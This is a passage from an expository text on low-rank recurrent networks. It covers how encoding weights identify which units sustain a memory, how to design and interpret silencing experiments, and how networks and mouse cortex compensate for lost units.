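Dinc and colleagues examined the weights of 50 networks, each with 100 units, on the 3-bit task. Across units, the pairwise correlations between the encoding, embedding and input weights were 0.87, 0.90 and 0.97. Even at 0.87, one weight accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the other. Some units had almost no encoding or embedding weight, so they were neither tuned nor involved in the memory. Few units, if any, were tuned-only, so an experimenter who selected the best-tuned units in these networks would have selected mostly coding units. Dinc and colleagues had added the tuned-only units in their demonstrations by hand.

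The way the networks were trained weakens this evidence, however. Dinc and colleagues trained full-rank networks on the flip-flop, then trained rank-3 networks to reproduce their activity, and the weights come from the rank-3 networks. *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, by Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, introduced this method to infer a network from neural recordings. Like other methods based on activity, it cannot show how the encoding weights are spread over the units. If the original were the five-unit network and the fit began with equal encoding weights, every unit, including E, would end with 0.72, because the five units have identical activity and would receive identical updates. Fitting could thus turn a tuned-only unit into a coding unit. The correlations accurately describe the fitted networks, but the original networks may have contained more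 tuned-only units. Decomposing the original connection table, or silencing units in the original network, would be a better test.

The correlations are also expected in theory, because holding a bit requires a sum of n × m greater than 1, so the two weights must tend to have the same sign. The correlation doesn't have to be as high as 0.87, since larger weights can make up for a lower correlation. Dinc and colleagues built working one-bit memories by drawing the weights at random with a correlation of 0.7.

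Training by small steps may account for the rest. Schuessler and colleagues analyzed a simplified case, a linear network that has to turn a constant input into a chosen output. If the network starts without recurrent connections, the first step makes the connection from unit j to unit i proportional to i's output weight times j's input weight. The embedding weights are then copies of the output weights, and the encoding weights are copies of the input weights, so a unit with a strong output weight and no input weight would be tuned-only. This first change produces almost no feedback, because the input and output weights are random and unrelated at the start. Later steps add products of two output weights and products of two input weights. These added terms make each unit send as strongly as it receives, and they provide the kind of feedback a memory needs. If nonlinear networks learn in a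 similar way, training on a memory task should make most tuned units into coding units.

Other tasks might leave more tuned-only units. A network that had to store two bits and also report whether they agree would need units that respond to the combination of the bits. These units could send their activity to the output without contributing to either bit. Such units are not inevitable, because Dinc and colleagues prove that a network can also carry such a result as an additional latent variable. Training on several tasks at once could produce units that sustain a variable for one task and only follow a variable for another. Such sharing is plausible, since researchers have used low-rank networks to explain how one recurrent population can serve several readouts, according to *The geometry of cognition* (2026). The single-task flip-flop networks cannot show how often either situation arises.

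### Networks with a different equation

The theory so far treats a unit's activity as its output. In the other common form, the leaky-current network, the state x of a unit is its incoming current, and the unit sends tanh(x) to the others:

τ dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + input

With a low-rank W, the currents settle into combinations of the embedding weights, so that x_i = Σ m_ip κ_p when there is no input. Researchers usually define κ from this relation. For a single variable,

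κ = Σ m x / Σ m²

The embedding weights now determine both how a unit responds to κ and how its current contributes to κ. As long as the currents keep the pattern set by the embedding weights, κ follows the same equation as before.

The definition becomes misleading when an experimenter pushes the currents out of that pattern. In a leaky-current version of the five-unit network, κ is the average of the five currents. Raising E's current by 1 raises κ by 0.2, just as raising A's would, although E still sends nothing to any unit. Lowering the currents of A, B, C and D by 5 each and raising E's by 20 leaves the average at 3.5946, but A, B, C and D are now at −1.41, and their feedback drives them to −3.59. The bit flips even though the disturbance itself did not change κ. In a leaky-current network, a disturbance orthogonal to the embedding weights decays, but it can change κ as it decays because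 it passes through the tanh.

Whichever equation a network uses, a unit whose column in W is zero cannot affect the other units through the recurrent connections, so the encoding weights are still the right place to look for a unit's role. The equation affects only the rule for which patterns of activity are harmless.

### Connections outside the low-rank part

The theory is exact only if the network has no connections beyond the low-rank part. Dinc and colleagues added 100 tuned-only units to a trained 2-bit network and then connected all 200 units at random, with connections about twice as variable as the structured ones. The tuned-only units now had strong connections to the coding units, and nobody could have identified them from individual connections. Even so, pulses to the tuned-only units did not switch the memory, because random connections send each coding unit an unrelated signal,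 and these signals largely cancel in the weighted sum that makes up κ.

The effects of random connections cancel less reliably if the connections were present during training. Schuessler and colleagues also trained networks that started with random recurrent connections, W0, and examined how training changed them. The change had low rank, and 2 to 10 components were enough for the three tasks, but the networks also depended on W0. When the researchers shuffled the entries of W0 and kept the learned change, performance fell sharply unless W0 was very weak, so the learned change evidently relied on the particular random connections present at the start.

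In such networks it is best to decompose only the learned change and leave the starting weights, W0, in place, because W0 makes up most of the full weight matrix and could dominate its largest components. The resulting encoding weights are still incomplete, because a unit with no encoding weight in the learned change may drive coding units through W0 and so affect the memory indirectly. This problem may be manageable, since *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* reports that even networks trained without constraints on their connections rely on a low-dimensional part of their connectivity to function. But if the starting weights are no longer available, a low encoding weight is weaker evidence that a unit is idle.

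### The output weights as a second route

A unit can also affect behaviour without acting through κ, because the network's output is a weighted sum of unit activities. In the five-unit network, E would do this if it contributed to the output. Dinc and colleagues prove that the output depends on κ alone only if the output weights are a combination of the encoding weights, in which case a unit with no encoding weight also has no output weight.

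The alignment step will not reveal a violation of this condition. In normal operation E follows κ, so κ predicts the output perfectly even when half of the output comes from E. The remedy is to inspect the output weights directly, or to treat each output as another latent variable with the output weights as its encoding weights. No unit receives this variable as input, so it cannot help sustain the memory, but a unit that contributes to it can still change the network's behavior.

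One also cannot infer the output weights from which units are most active. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) express the size of the output as the product of the overall size of the output weights, the overall size of the activity, and the correlation between the two patterns. The activity cannot be very small if the network is to operate stably despite noise. Small output weights therefore require a high correlation to make the output large enough, an arrangement they call aligned. If the output weights are large, the correlation must be low to keep the output from being too large, which they call oblique. They could produce either arrangement in five different tasks just by choosing the size of the output weights before training.

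In one of these tasks, the network had to produce a signal that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise. Schuessler and colleagues tried to reconstruct this output from the two leading principal components, the patterns of activity that varied most. The reconstruction was almost perfect in the aligned network (R² = 0.99) but failed in the oblique network (R² = 0.005), where a good reconstruction needed eight components. Yet the activity was about equally complex in both networks, with four or five components covering 90 per cent of the variance. In the oblique network, the dominant activity rotated in the same direction whichever way the output turned. The rotation that produced the output was in components so small that an analysis of the largest ones would have missed it.

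A quiet unit with a large output weight can thus matter more to behaviour than a very active unit with a small one. Oblique networks are particularly vulnerable to noise, because their large output weights amplify any fluctuation along them. Schuessler and colleagues found that these networks develop an extra negative feedback loop that suppresses such fluctuations. If an experimenter pushes the activity of an oblique network in the direction of its output weights, the recurrent connections will counteract the push, so the lasting effect on behaviour may be much smaller than the output weights alone would suggest.

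## Silencing units one set at a time

One can predict what each unit does from the weights of a trained network, but the prediction can fail if the low-rank approximation leaves something out or if a unit acts through a pathway that nobody examined. Silencing the units while the network performs its task tests the prediction directly.

### Choices in a silencing experiment

Silencing a unit means replacing its activity with another value, usually zero. For tanh units that rest near +1 or −1, zero is neutral because it is halfway between the two memories. Holding unit A of the five-unit network at zero lowers κ from 3.59 to 2.67, and the bit survives. Zero is less neutral for the common ReLU unit, which outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose such a unit has an activity of 7 for one memory and 5 for the other. Setting it to zero removes the difference between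 the memories, but it also removes the unit's average activity of 6, which the rest of the network may need for unrelated reasons. Holding the unit at 6 removes only the difference. If the memory is lost when the unit is held at zero but survives when it is held at its mean, the network needed the unit's steady activity but not its information about the bit.

The mean can also be a value the unit never takes, such as 5 for a unit that is always at 0 or 10. A value from another trial avoids this, but the result depends on which trial it comes from. If that trial held the opposite bit, the unit pushes κ towards the wrong memory, which is more disruptive than silencing it. Setting A to −0.9985 while the network holds the positive bit lowers κ to 1.58. With A and B both at zero, κ settles at 1.68 and the bit survives, but with both at −0.9985 the bit flips. This swap tests whether A and B can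 influence the bit, so the flip doesn't show that the network needs them.

The experimenter also has to decide which connections to cut, because a unit may feed the output directly. To test the unit's role in the memory, the experimenter cuts its connections to the other recurrent units and keeps its connections to the output.

When to silence a unit depends on the claim being tested. Silencing it between pulses, after the network has settled, tests whether it helps to sustain the bit, and silencing it during a pulse tests whether it helps to load the bit. If an experimenter blocks all outgoing connections of A, B, C and D for two time constants, their activities decay to about 0.135 but keep their sign, so κ starts at 0.49 when the block ends and grows back to 3.59. If the experimenter instead overwrites the four activities with zero, κ is exactly zero when the silencing ends, and the bit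 is lost. A memory can therefore survive a brief block even if it depends entirely on the blocked units. To test whether the remaining units can hold the bit alone, the silencing has to last for many time constants.

Silencing one unit at a time makes it easiest to tell what caused a change, but it misses units that can substitute for one another. Silencing larger sets reveals some of these units but does more general damage. A useful compromise is to rank the units, silence more and more of them in that order, and plot performance against the number silenced. Rankings can then be compared by how many units must be silenced to halve performance.

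Overall accuracy is a poor outcome measure by itself. A flip-flop network that gets stuck at +1 after silencing is right on every positive interval and wrong on every negative one, so it averages 50 per cent, the same as a network that guesses. Reporting accuracy separately for each condition distinguishes the two. It also helps to measure the variable directly, for instance by decoding the bit from the units that are still active, because a network can still store the bit when its output is wrong.

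Finally, the effect needs a baseline from random sets that have the same number of units and change by a similar amount when silenced. Many units in a ReLU network may be nearly inactive, and setting an inactive unit to zero changes nothing, so random sets matched only for number could look harmless because their units are inactive. Units should be matched for their typical distance from zero if silencing sets them to zero, or for how much they vary around their mean if it sets them to the mean. The experimenter draws many such sets, perhaps a thousand, and checks how often one does as much damage as the chosen set.

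### States that the intact network never reaches

Even a well-controlled silencing experiment puts the network into an unusual state. In the five-unit network, no pulse that reaches all the units in the same way could leave A at zero and the others near 1. If behaviour then changes, the cause may be the unusual state rather than the loss of anything A contributed.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that such states are nearly unavoidable when an experimenter replaces units' values with values from other trials, even though each value is normal for its unit. Enough swaps will produce a state outside the natural set unless every combination of the units' individual values already occurs naturally. A set without gaps or dents meets this condition only if it is a box whose sides run parallel to the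 units' axes. Units that jointly hold a variable rise and fall together, so their combined values are far from filling a box. Tuned units, which experimenters most want to silence, are therefore especially likely to cause the problem.

Leaving the natural set can be harmless, as when small opposite changes to A and B leave κ unchanged. It can mislead when the new state engages a part of the network that is normally idle. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which three ReLU units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural inputs activate only the first two units. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to a class B input, a common way to test whether a direction in activity space encodes the class. The score becomes positive, which seems to confirm that the direction encodes the class. But for one of the two class B inputs, the whole score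 comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates.

In another of their examples, the damage comes from breaking a balance. A decision depends on the sign of

y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4

and in every natural state h1 equals h2, so these two cancel and only h3 and h4 matter. Grant and colleagues flip the decision by giving h2 a value from another input. Silencing can do the same. The natural state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1, and setting h2 to zero gives y = +2. The decision has changed although h1 and h2 together never affected it.

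They think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models but could arise where the activity feeding a layer has low rank. That makes it more of a worry for low-rank recurrent networks. We can add two units, G and H, to the five-unit network, with embedding weights of 1 and encoding weights of +5 and −5. Between pulses their activities are equal and their contributions cancel, so the sum of n × m is still 3.6. Silencing G alone lowers the sum to −1.4, and κ decays to zero. G is a coding unit, and this result correctly shows that the network cannot hold the bit when only G is silenced. But it would be wrong to infer that the memory depends on G, because the network holds the bit equally well with both G and H removed.

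Whether an unnatural state matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the bit survives without A, the experiment has to test a network without A. If the claim is that A sustains the bit in the intact network, the experimenter must rule out that silencing A caused some unrelated disturbance. One check is to compare the remaining units' activity with their activity in the intact network. Each unit should stay within its normal range, and their joint state should be about as close to some state recorded in the intact network as those recorded states are to one another. Another check is to scale down A's activity gradually. An effect that grows steadily from small changes is less likely to come from an unnatural state than one that appears only when the activity reaches zero.

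Grant and colleagues also recommend testing in several contexts. In an extension of their small circuit, a context signal normally has to exceed 1 to change the answer, but in the altered state it does so above 0.75. An experimenter who tried only signals below 0.75 would have missed this difference. No one can test every context, so silencing that appears harmless may still have an effect in contexts that weren't tested.

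### Silencing in a network that remembers a place

Hawes and Nolan ran a silencing study on this scale with the position-tracking networks from the last section. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. An agent moves along a track 200 units long and has to stop in a reward zone between 95 and 105. At each step it chooses to stop or go, and going moves it forward by a random amount. A cue marks the zone on half of the trials. On the other half, the agent can find the zone only by adding up its speeds since the start, so the variable it has to remember is its location.

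They trained 162 models, using three random starts for each of 54 designs. The designs varied in the number and kind of recurrent units and in the layers before and after the recurrent layer. About half of the models learned the task well enough to keep. Most of the detailed results come from one network of 512 ReLU units, with repeats in the others.

To measure what each unit does, Hawes and Nolan fed the network a prepared run at constant speed and computed the probability of stopping at every point on the track. They then repeated the run with one unit's recurrent output set to zero and its connections to the output layers intact. The unit's displacement score is the distance that the peak in stopping probability moved. Random speeds and the agent's own stops cannot affect the score, because the input is the same every time. Keeping the output connections also ensures that a unit cannot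 score highly just by feeding the stop decision directly. A unit whose loss flattened the peak without moving it would score zero, so they also recorded the peak's height and width.

They compared this ranking with two that need no silencing. One ordered the units by how strongly their activity correlated with location, and the other by their loading on a principal component (how much each unit contributed to it). The first two components trace out the agent's location, so an experimenter who had only recordings might well choose units this way.

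Changing the activity of fewer than 2 per cent of the units (at most ten in this network) predictably shifted the stopping place when those units had the highest displacement scores. Choosing units by component loading alone required larger sets. The changes included multiplying the units' output by 0.3 or 2.25 as well as setting it to zero, so the shift did not depend on silencing the units completely. For comparison, random sets of units were silenced and the results averaged over five draws. These sets matched the chosen ones in size but not in activity.

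To compare units with roughly similar tuning, Hawes and Nolan took the 16 units most strongly correlated with location and silenced the eight with higher displacement scores and, separately, the eight with lower ones. They did the same with two groups of five among the ten units with the largest loadings on the second component. Units with similar activity profiles or similar loadings could differ markedly in their effect on behaviour. Units A and E in the five-unit network showed the same pattern, but this network learned its own weights, and the difference here is one of degree. Other units may still be able to replace a unit with a low score.

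### Silencing a pattern instead of a unit

A variable spread over hundreds of units may be easier to remove by fixing a pattern of activity across them. Hawes and Nolan converted the network's activity at each step into amounts of its principal components, fixed one of these amounts, and converted back to unit activities. The conversion subtracts each unit's mean, so fixing a component at zero holds that pattern at its average. This is equivalent to mean replacement applied to a weighted sum of units.

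Components 1, 2 and 4 were necessary for the task. Component 3, which reflects speed, mattered only when speeds differed from those in training. Component 6 accounted for 4.1 per cent of the variance in activity, but clamping it cut performance on uncued trials by 93 per cent. Location remained about as easy to decode, so component 6 probably does not hold the location. It must help in some other way to turn the location into a correct stop.

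An unnatural network state could have caused the 93 per cent loss, so Hawes and Nolan checked for one. With the component clamped, the activity stayed on its usual looping path and single units stayed within their usual range. They also multiplied all recurrent weights by 1.1 as a deliberately crude disturbance. Reward fell to 12.8 per cent, a failure too similar to distinguish the two disturbances by behaviour alone, but this time the activity moved far outside its normal region.

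Small components of the weights can matter in a similar way. As the last section described, the network could earn most of its reward with a handful of connectivity components but needed hundreds to stop precisely. To find out why, Hawes and Nolan changed the speed for a single step. This disrupted the location estimate, which is held mainly by the two largest components. The full network corrected the error on the next step, but a network with only two components did not. The smaller components supply the correction through many weak signals, which matter most at unfamiliar speeds. At half the usual speeds, a network cut down to 128 components no longer earned any reward on uncued trials.

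In tests at half speed, removing the feedback of either of the two leading components onto itself reduced uncued reward to zero. Removing the self-feedback of any component from the fourth onwards had no effect, but removing the later components' combined input to either leading component also reduced reward to zero. A low-rank copy of such a network is therefore a poor place to test which units matter. The copy may keep the memory but lack the error correction, so units that mainly correct errors would seem useless in it. They could also seem useless in the full network if tests were run only at the training speed.

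### Other ways of choosing the units

Three other studies silenced units in different kinds of models. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, used a network that predicts the next word of a text. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*, used models of a brain region that processes taste. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, used a network that controls a simulated rat's body.

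| Study | How they chose units | Replacement value | When | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawes and Nolan | effect of silencing each unit alone | zero | whole trial | random sets, and sets ranked by tuning |
| Lakretz and colleagues | effect of silencing each unit alone | zero | whole sentence | all other single units |
| Lang and colleagues | shape of the tuning curve | zero | whole trial, or 1.2 seconds | a larger set of units without that tuning |
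| Merel and colleagues | change in activity during a movement | mean | between two taps | units in another layer |

The language model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with 1,300 units in two layers. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose units have gates that control what each one stores, keeps and passes on. In a sentence such as "the boy near the cars greets", the network has to retain the information that the subject is singular, although a plural noun comes just before the verb. Lakretz and colleagues checked whether the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, and repeated the test with each unit in turn fixed at zero.

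Silencing unit 776 or unit 988 reduced accuracy the most. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and the verb fell from 92.0 to 48.0 per cent. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun in between fell from 87.2 to 54.2 per cent. Silencing either unit had little effect on the other type of sentence, probably because the input gate of unit 776 opens only for plural subjects and that of unit 988 only for singular ones. When the subject has the other number, the unit's value would then already be close to zero, so setting it to zero would change little. On easy sentences, where the verb comes right after the subject, accuracy stayed high whichever single unit was silenced.

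The other 1,298 units also carried information about number. Lakretz and colleagues could decode the subject's number from them for several words, but at the second noun the decoder's output began to match that noun's number instead. Ten of these units had output weights that favoured singular or plural verbs, much like the two main units. Silencing the ten together impaired performance on easy sentences more than silencing nearly any of 1,000 random sets of the same size (p < 0.01). So the network had a long-range store for number that depended on two units and a short-range store spread across more units, and only the choice of test sentences could separate them. On a mixed set of natural sentences, silencing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but silencing unit 988 had no comparable effect, so an experimenter using only that test would have missed unit 988.

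The main findings also held in networks trained from other random starting weights. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) found a similarly sparse mechanism in an Italian model, for gender as well as number.

Lang and colleagues started from tuning instead. They recorded from the gustatory cortex of mice that tasted mixtures of sugar and salt and then licked left or right according to which was stronger. For each of 23 sessions, they trained a recurrent network to make the same choices, with about 17 per cent of its units also trained to match the recorded neurons. They sorted all 3,681 units by their tuning curves, and some units fell into more than one group. The activity of 885 linear units rose or fell steadily with the proportion of sugar at some point in the trial. The activity of 987 units jumped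 between two levels according to which taste was stronger, and that of 943 jumped according to the coming choice. The other 2,092 units, 56.8 per cent of the total, never fitted any of these patterns.

Silencing any of the three tuned groups significantly reduced accuracy (p < 0.001 for each), but silencing the 2,092 other units did not (p = 0.197). Silencing the other units also barely changed the direction in activity space that best separated the stimuli. The new direction's overlap with the original was 0.947, where 1 means no change, compared with 0.208 when the linear units were silenced. Silencing the linear units reduced accuracy in the first 1.2 seconds after the taste arrived but not in the last 1.2 seconds before the choice. For the two kinds of step unit, silencing reduced accuracy only in the later period.

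The larger comparison set rules out the explanation that removing a quarter of any network would break it, but it is not matched for activity. Only 29 per cent of the 2,092 other units responded to taste, compared with about 77 per cent of the tuned units, calculated from Lang and colleagues' totals. Silencing some of the others may have done no harm because they did little in this task. The three tuned groups also overlap heavily. Their sizes add up to 2,815, but they contain only 1,589 different units, so silencing the linear units also removes many of the step units. The effects of the three groups are therefore not three separate findings. Random sets of about 900 units, matched for firing rate, would be a better baseline.

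Silencing also seems to have disturbed the networks more generally. It left some so biased towards one side that Lang and colleagues could use only 14 of the 23 networks in their main analysis of population activity. The units' firing rates are never negative, so setting hundreds of them to zero removes a lot of steady drive along with any information. Holding the units at their mean rates would show how much of the damage came from losing that drive. The decision unit adds up the firing rates of all the others, so silencing also cut the direct route to the choice, which Hawes and Nolan had left open in their displacement score.

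Merel and colleagues did hold silenced units at their means. Their simulated rat had to touch a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart, and one version of it reached the ball with a spinning jump. A core layer of the network learned to predict reward, and its output fed policy layers that controlled the movements. With 64 of the 128 units in the last policy layer silenced, the rat could no longer do the jump. With core units silenced, the rat could still jump but sometimes missed the ball. A success rate would have counted both as failures, but the difference in movement suggested that the two layers had different roles. The evidence is fairly weak, since it comes from two trained networks and partly from single example trials. Half a layer is also a large set, and silencing a random half might have disrupted the jump just as much.

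### Is it circular to rank units by silencing them?

If an experimenter uses the same trials to pick the units whose silencing does the most damage and to measure that damage, the selection alone can produce an apparent effect. Suppose that silencing any of 512 units has no effect, but that each measured shift of the stopping place contains a random error. The eight units with the largest shifts will then appear to move the stopping place by about two and a half times the typical error. On new trials, their average shift would be close to zero.

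As with linear readouts, the remedy is to rank the units on one set of trials, fix the list, and then silence those units, along with matched random sets, on trials not used for the ranking. An effect due to chance will shrink on the new trials, unlike a real one. In the language model, the effects are too large for chance to be a serious explanation. Silencing unit 776 lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points. With 600 sentences in each condition, the sampling error of an accuracy near 90 per cent is about 1.2 points, so the largest of 1,300 chance deviations would be around 4 points.

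The displacement score has no such random error because it comes from a fixed run without noise, but a unit's effect at one constant speed might not carry over to other conditions. Hawes and Nolan therefore tested their sets on ordinary trials, with random speeds and several units silenced together, and the small sets still shifted the stopping place. They also repeated the tests with speeds halved and doubled, and in networks with other designs and random starts. The repeats in other networks test the ranking method rather than the original list of units, because unit 40 in one network does not correspond to unit 40 in another, and each network needs its own ranking.

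Ranking units by silencing effect uses the same kind of outcome that the ranking is later judged on, while ranking them by tuning does not. The comparison is therefore unfair even on held-out trials, and it is hardly surprising that the ranking by silencing effect needs fewer units. The comparison does show that tuning is a poor substitute for the silencing effect. To show that some other property identifies the important units, one has to choose them by that property before silencing anything. Lakretz and colleagues did this with a second group of units, chosen because a linear readout of sentence structure gave them unusually large weights. Silencing this group hurt agreement across an intervening noun significantly more than silencing random sets of equal size in four of five tests, and the difference narrowly missed significance in the fifth (p = 0.052).

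Even a held-out test repeats the same intervention, so it cannot show that the damage came from losing the variable rather than from an unnatural state. Showing that requires a different kind of evidence, which Lakretz and colleagues found for the two number units in the intact network. The units' gates stored the subject's number and kept the next noun from changing it, and their output weights separated singular from plural verbs.

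## Why silencing can leave behaviour intact: backup units and recruitment

Several mechanisms can preserve a network's behaviour after the loss of a coding unit. They differ in how they affect the activity of the remaining units and in when they fail.

### Spare drive in an attractor

In the five-unit network, the memory survives although nothing makes up for the silenced unit. Holding a bit takes a sum of n × m greater than 1, and the four coding units together supply 3.6. Each one that an experimenter holds at zero removes 0.9:

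| Coding units silenced | Sum of n × m | κ at rest | Activity of each remaining coding unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.6 | 3.59 | 0.9985 |
| one | 2.7 | 2.67 | 0.9905 |
| two | 1.8 | 1.68 | 0.9327 |
| three | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining units become less active when κ falls, because κ drives them. The sign of κ survives the loss of two units only because the network had more feedback than it needed. A, B, C and D are backup units for one another, but silencing one does not recruit the others.

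A unit can also become necessary while its activity hardly changes. Silencing C does no harm in the intact network, but it destroys the memory once A and B are at zero. Losing A and B lowers C's activity only from 0.9985 to 0.9327, so a recording of C would provide little evidence that the memory had come to depend on it.

The memory that survives silencing is more fragile than the original. Suppose a disturbance suddenly lowers κ by 2. In the intact network, κ drops from 3.59 to 1.59 and then recovers. With two units silenced, κ drops from 1.68 to −0.32, and the network settles in the wrong memory. Both networks would perform perfectly on undisturbed trials, but testing them with noise in the network would reveal the difference.

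Spare drive protects a binary variable because only the sign of κ matters. If κ represented a graded quantity, such as eye position, silencing one unit would cause an error of about a quarter.

### Error-correcting feedback

A network can protect a graded value if the remaining units raise their activity by the right amount. Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, showed that a network of spiking neurons can do this immediately, with no change in its connections. They assume that other cells read a signal x from the network as a weighted sum of firing rates, x̂ = Σ D r, and that the network's activity minimises

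E = (x − x̂)² + βC(r)

The first term is the readout error. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by β, which is low when the neurons fire little and share the activity among them.

In their smallest example, the readout is the sum of two neurons' firing rates. The signal x is 300, and each neuron fires at about 150 spikes per second. If neuron 1 dies and nothing else changes, the readout drops to 150. Downstream cells could correct for this by doubling the weight they give to neuron 2, or neuron 2 could double its rate. If the penalty on firing is r1² + r2², E is smallest when two neurons each fire at x/(2 + β), or when a single neuron fires at x/(1 + β). With β = 0.01, neuron 2 should go from 149.3 to 297.0 spikes per second after neuron 1 dies, and the readout then falls only from 298.5 to 297.0.

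The network reaches this minimum because the signal excites both neurons and each neuron inhibits the other. Apart from the small cost term, each neuron's voltage is proportional to the current error, x − x̂. The neuron that reaches its threshold first spikes, which raises x̂ and lowers both voltages, so the two take turns firing. After neuron 1 dies, neuron 2 loses that inhibition, reaches its threshold sooner and fires twice as often. The same principle works in a network of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons. The readout still followed the signal after Barrett and colleagues removed 75 per cent of the excitatory neurons, and then also 75 per cent of the inhibitory ones.

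Recovery fails when no possible combination of firing rates gives the right readout. Barrett and colleagues call this limit the recovery boundary, and demonstrated it in a network of 32 neurons that represented two signals. The network compensated for the loss of a quarter of its neurons, but not for the loss of a half that included every neuron with a negative weight for the first signal. Firing rates cannot be negative, so the remaining neurons could not produce a negative readout of that signal. The readout of the first signal therefore failed whenever the signal was negative, while the readout of the second stayed largely intact.

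Which neurons are missing can therefore matter more than how many. When Barrett and colleagues removed neurons at random, the same network tolerated losses of 70 to 80 per cent if firing rates were unlimited, but only 40 to 50 per cent if they were capped at 80 spikes per second. By contrast, a network of four neurons whose weights pointed in four evenly spaced directions could not compensate for losing even one. The other three did not change their firing, because no change would have reduced the error.

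In a recording, this kind of compensation looks different from spare drive. Neurons with tuning similar to that of the silenced ones fire more, and neurons with dissimilar tuning tend to fire less, whereas in the five-unit network all the remaining units become slightly less active. An experimenter who records during silencing can use this difference to tell the two mechanisms apart. Barrett and colleagues made a first comparison with data from the eye-movement system of goldfish, a sensory system of crickets and the visual cortex. However, few experiments have measured firing directly after neurons are lost, and Barrett and colleagues leave a strict test to future work.

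In these simulations the signal keeps arriving, so the network can keep comparing its estimate with the signal. A flip-flop network receives its signal only as a brief pulse. After the pulse, nothing outside the network indicates that κ should be 3.59 rather than 2.67, so the network needs a second copy of the memory to correct an error.

### Modules that restore one another

The premotor cortex of mice appears to have two such copies, one in each hemisphere. While a mouse plans a movement, neurons on both sides fire differently depending on which movement is coming. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (2016), Li, Daie and colleagues silenced one side during planning, and the network quickly restored the activity specific to the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, this activity did not return. After they cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of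 fibres that joins the hemispheres, each side could maintain the activity alone.

Two copies of the five-unit network show how one side can restore the other without being disrupted by it. Call their variables κ1 and κ2, and give each unit an extra input equal to a tenth of the other copy's variable. Then

τ dκ1/dt = −κ1 + 3.6 tanh(κ1 + 0.1 κ2)

and the equation for κ2 is the same with the two variables exchanged. Suppose both copies hold the positive bit and an experimenter holds every unit of the first copy at zero. The second copy loses its extra input, but κ2 falls by only about 0.003 because its units are nearly saturated. When the silencing ends, κ1 is at zero, where the tanh is steep, and an input of 0.36 from the second copy starts it growing towards the positive state. A small change in the input from one copy has about 600 times more effect on a copy at zero than on a copy at rest.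 If the experimenter silences both copies, neither has a bit to pass on, and noise determines what they hold afterwards.

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, found a similar dependence on state in mice. The animals felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and licked left or right to report it. Chen and colleagues recorded from both sides of the premotor cortex at once and silenced one side with light during the wait. On average, silencing reduced the difference in firing between left and right trials at the end of the wait from 2.87 to 2.24 spikes per second, and accuracy fell only from 83.9 to 77.3 per cent.

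However, the average hides large differences between mice. In some, each side kept its choice signal while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left side eliminated the signal on the right, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. Both sides tended to recover the signal by the end of the wait if it had survived on the unsilenced side, but neither did if it had been lost there. On ordinary trials, a linear readout from either side could predict where the mouse would lick. Recovery therefore required not only that both sides carry the information, but also that one side keep it while the other was silenced.

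It is hardly surprising that a side without a choice signal cannot restore the other. Better evidence for the mechanism comes from trials without silencing. Chen and colleagues predicted each side's next choice signal, X, from its own present value and that of the other side:

X(next) = αX(own) + βX(other)

They fitted one value of β for moments when a side's own signal was strong and another for moments when it was weak. The other side had more influence when the signal was weak, and the size of this influence predicted how well the mouse recovered after silencing. In a direct test, silencing one side disturbed the other more on trials when the other's signal had been weak beforehand.

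Chen and colleagues also trained recurrent networks made of two modules. These became robust without any silencing during training, but only if the units were nonlinear and the connections between modules started out weaker than those within them and stayed fixed during training. Some networks trained without these conditions formed attractors but could not recover from silencing. In the 30 robust networks that the researchers analysed, the influence of one module on the other depended on state much as it did in mice, although the networks had not been designed to do this. A flip-flop network whose connections can all change during training may therefore never develop modules that can restore each other.

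The networks may also explain why the two hemispheres were unequal in some mice. When one module received stronger sensory input, it came to drive the other. The mice had felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere came to drive the left. Whether one hemisphere can back up the other may therefore depend on details of the task.

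### How the time of measurement changes the result

If a network recovers after a brief silencing, the result depends on when the experimenter measures it. Voitov and Mrsic-Flogel (2022), in *Cortical feedback loops bind distributed representations of working memory*, trained mice to compare the orientation of a striped pattern with that of the previous one. The delay between patterns varied from 0.8 to 4 seconds. On some trials, the researchers used light to silence one area of cortex for 0.4 seconds at the start of the delay, then reduced the light over another 0.2 seconds.

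Silencing M2, a premotor area, increased errors when the delay was shorter than 1.6 seconds but had no significant effect when it was longer. Silencing AM, a visual area, increased errors at both short and long delays. An experiment with only long delays would have suggested that the memory did not need M2, and the two areas would have looked alike if all the delays had been short.

Longer delays were harder even without silencing, but performance still had room to get worse, since silencing AM worsened it. The neural recordings also point to recovery. While silencing M2, Voitov and Mrsic-Flogel recorded from the fibres that run from AM to M2. The signal that identified the remembered pattern weakened in the first 1.6 seconds and then returned. When they silenced AM and recorded from the fibres running the other way, the signal stayed weak throughout the delay. The fibres' average activity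 did not change significantly in either case, so an experimenter measuring only total activity would have missed both the loss and the recovery.

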